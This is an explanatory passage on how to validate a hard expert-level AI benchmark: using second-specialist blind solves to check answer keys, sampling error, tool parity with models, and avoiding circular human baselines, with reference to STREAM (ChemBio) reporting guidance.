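The objection that a general human baseline would be meaningless for this exam is largely right. A score of 1% from the public wouldn't show whether the questions were sound, and nobody claims that an educated adult should be able to answer them. Phrases such as "human-level performance" are also misleading for an exam that no individual could pass.

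Even without a general human baseline, the builder still needs to show that someone other than a question's author can reach the answer. The builder can do this by having a second specialist in the same narrow field solve each question blind, with enough time. Post-release audits of the exam did some of this checking, but they estimated how many answers were wrong and did not produce a human score.

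A random sample would be enough for a first estimate. If second experts match the answer key on 70 of 100 questions, the rate for the whole exam is probably between about 61% and 79%. The other 30 questions wouldn't all be faulty, because an expert can make a mistake or lack one obscure fact, but they would be the first to investigate.

A model that scores 50% on the same 100 questions would be 20 points behind the specialists. This comparison is useful as long as the builder explains that the human score combines many people, each working in their own field. The specialists should also have the same tools as the model. It isn't fair to compare a model without web search to someone with a week and a university library, although that person is still a good judge of whether the question has an answer.

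The builder might then drop the 30 questions that the second experts missed. This would probably improve the exam, but reporting a human score of 100% on the remaining 70 would repeat the error in the manufactured gap. A third group of experts would have to supply the baseline.

Finding qualified experts is expensive, and for some questions there may be only a handful in the world. When a human comparison isn't feasible, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to explain why, and to give and justify another reference point, such as expert judgement. If the builder of a closed-ended exam can't find a second expert for some questions, they could report scores on those questions separately.
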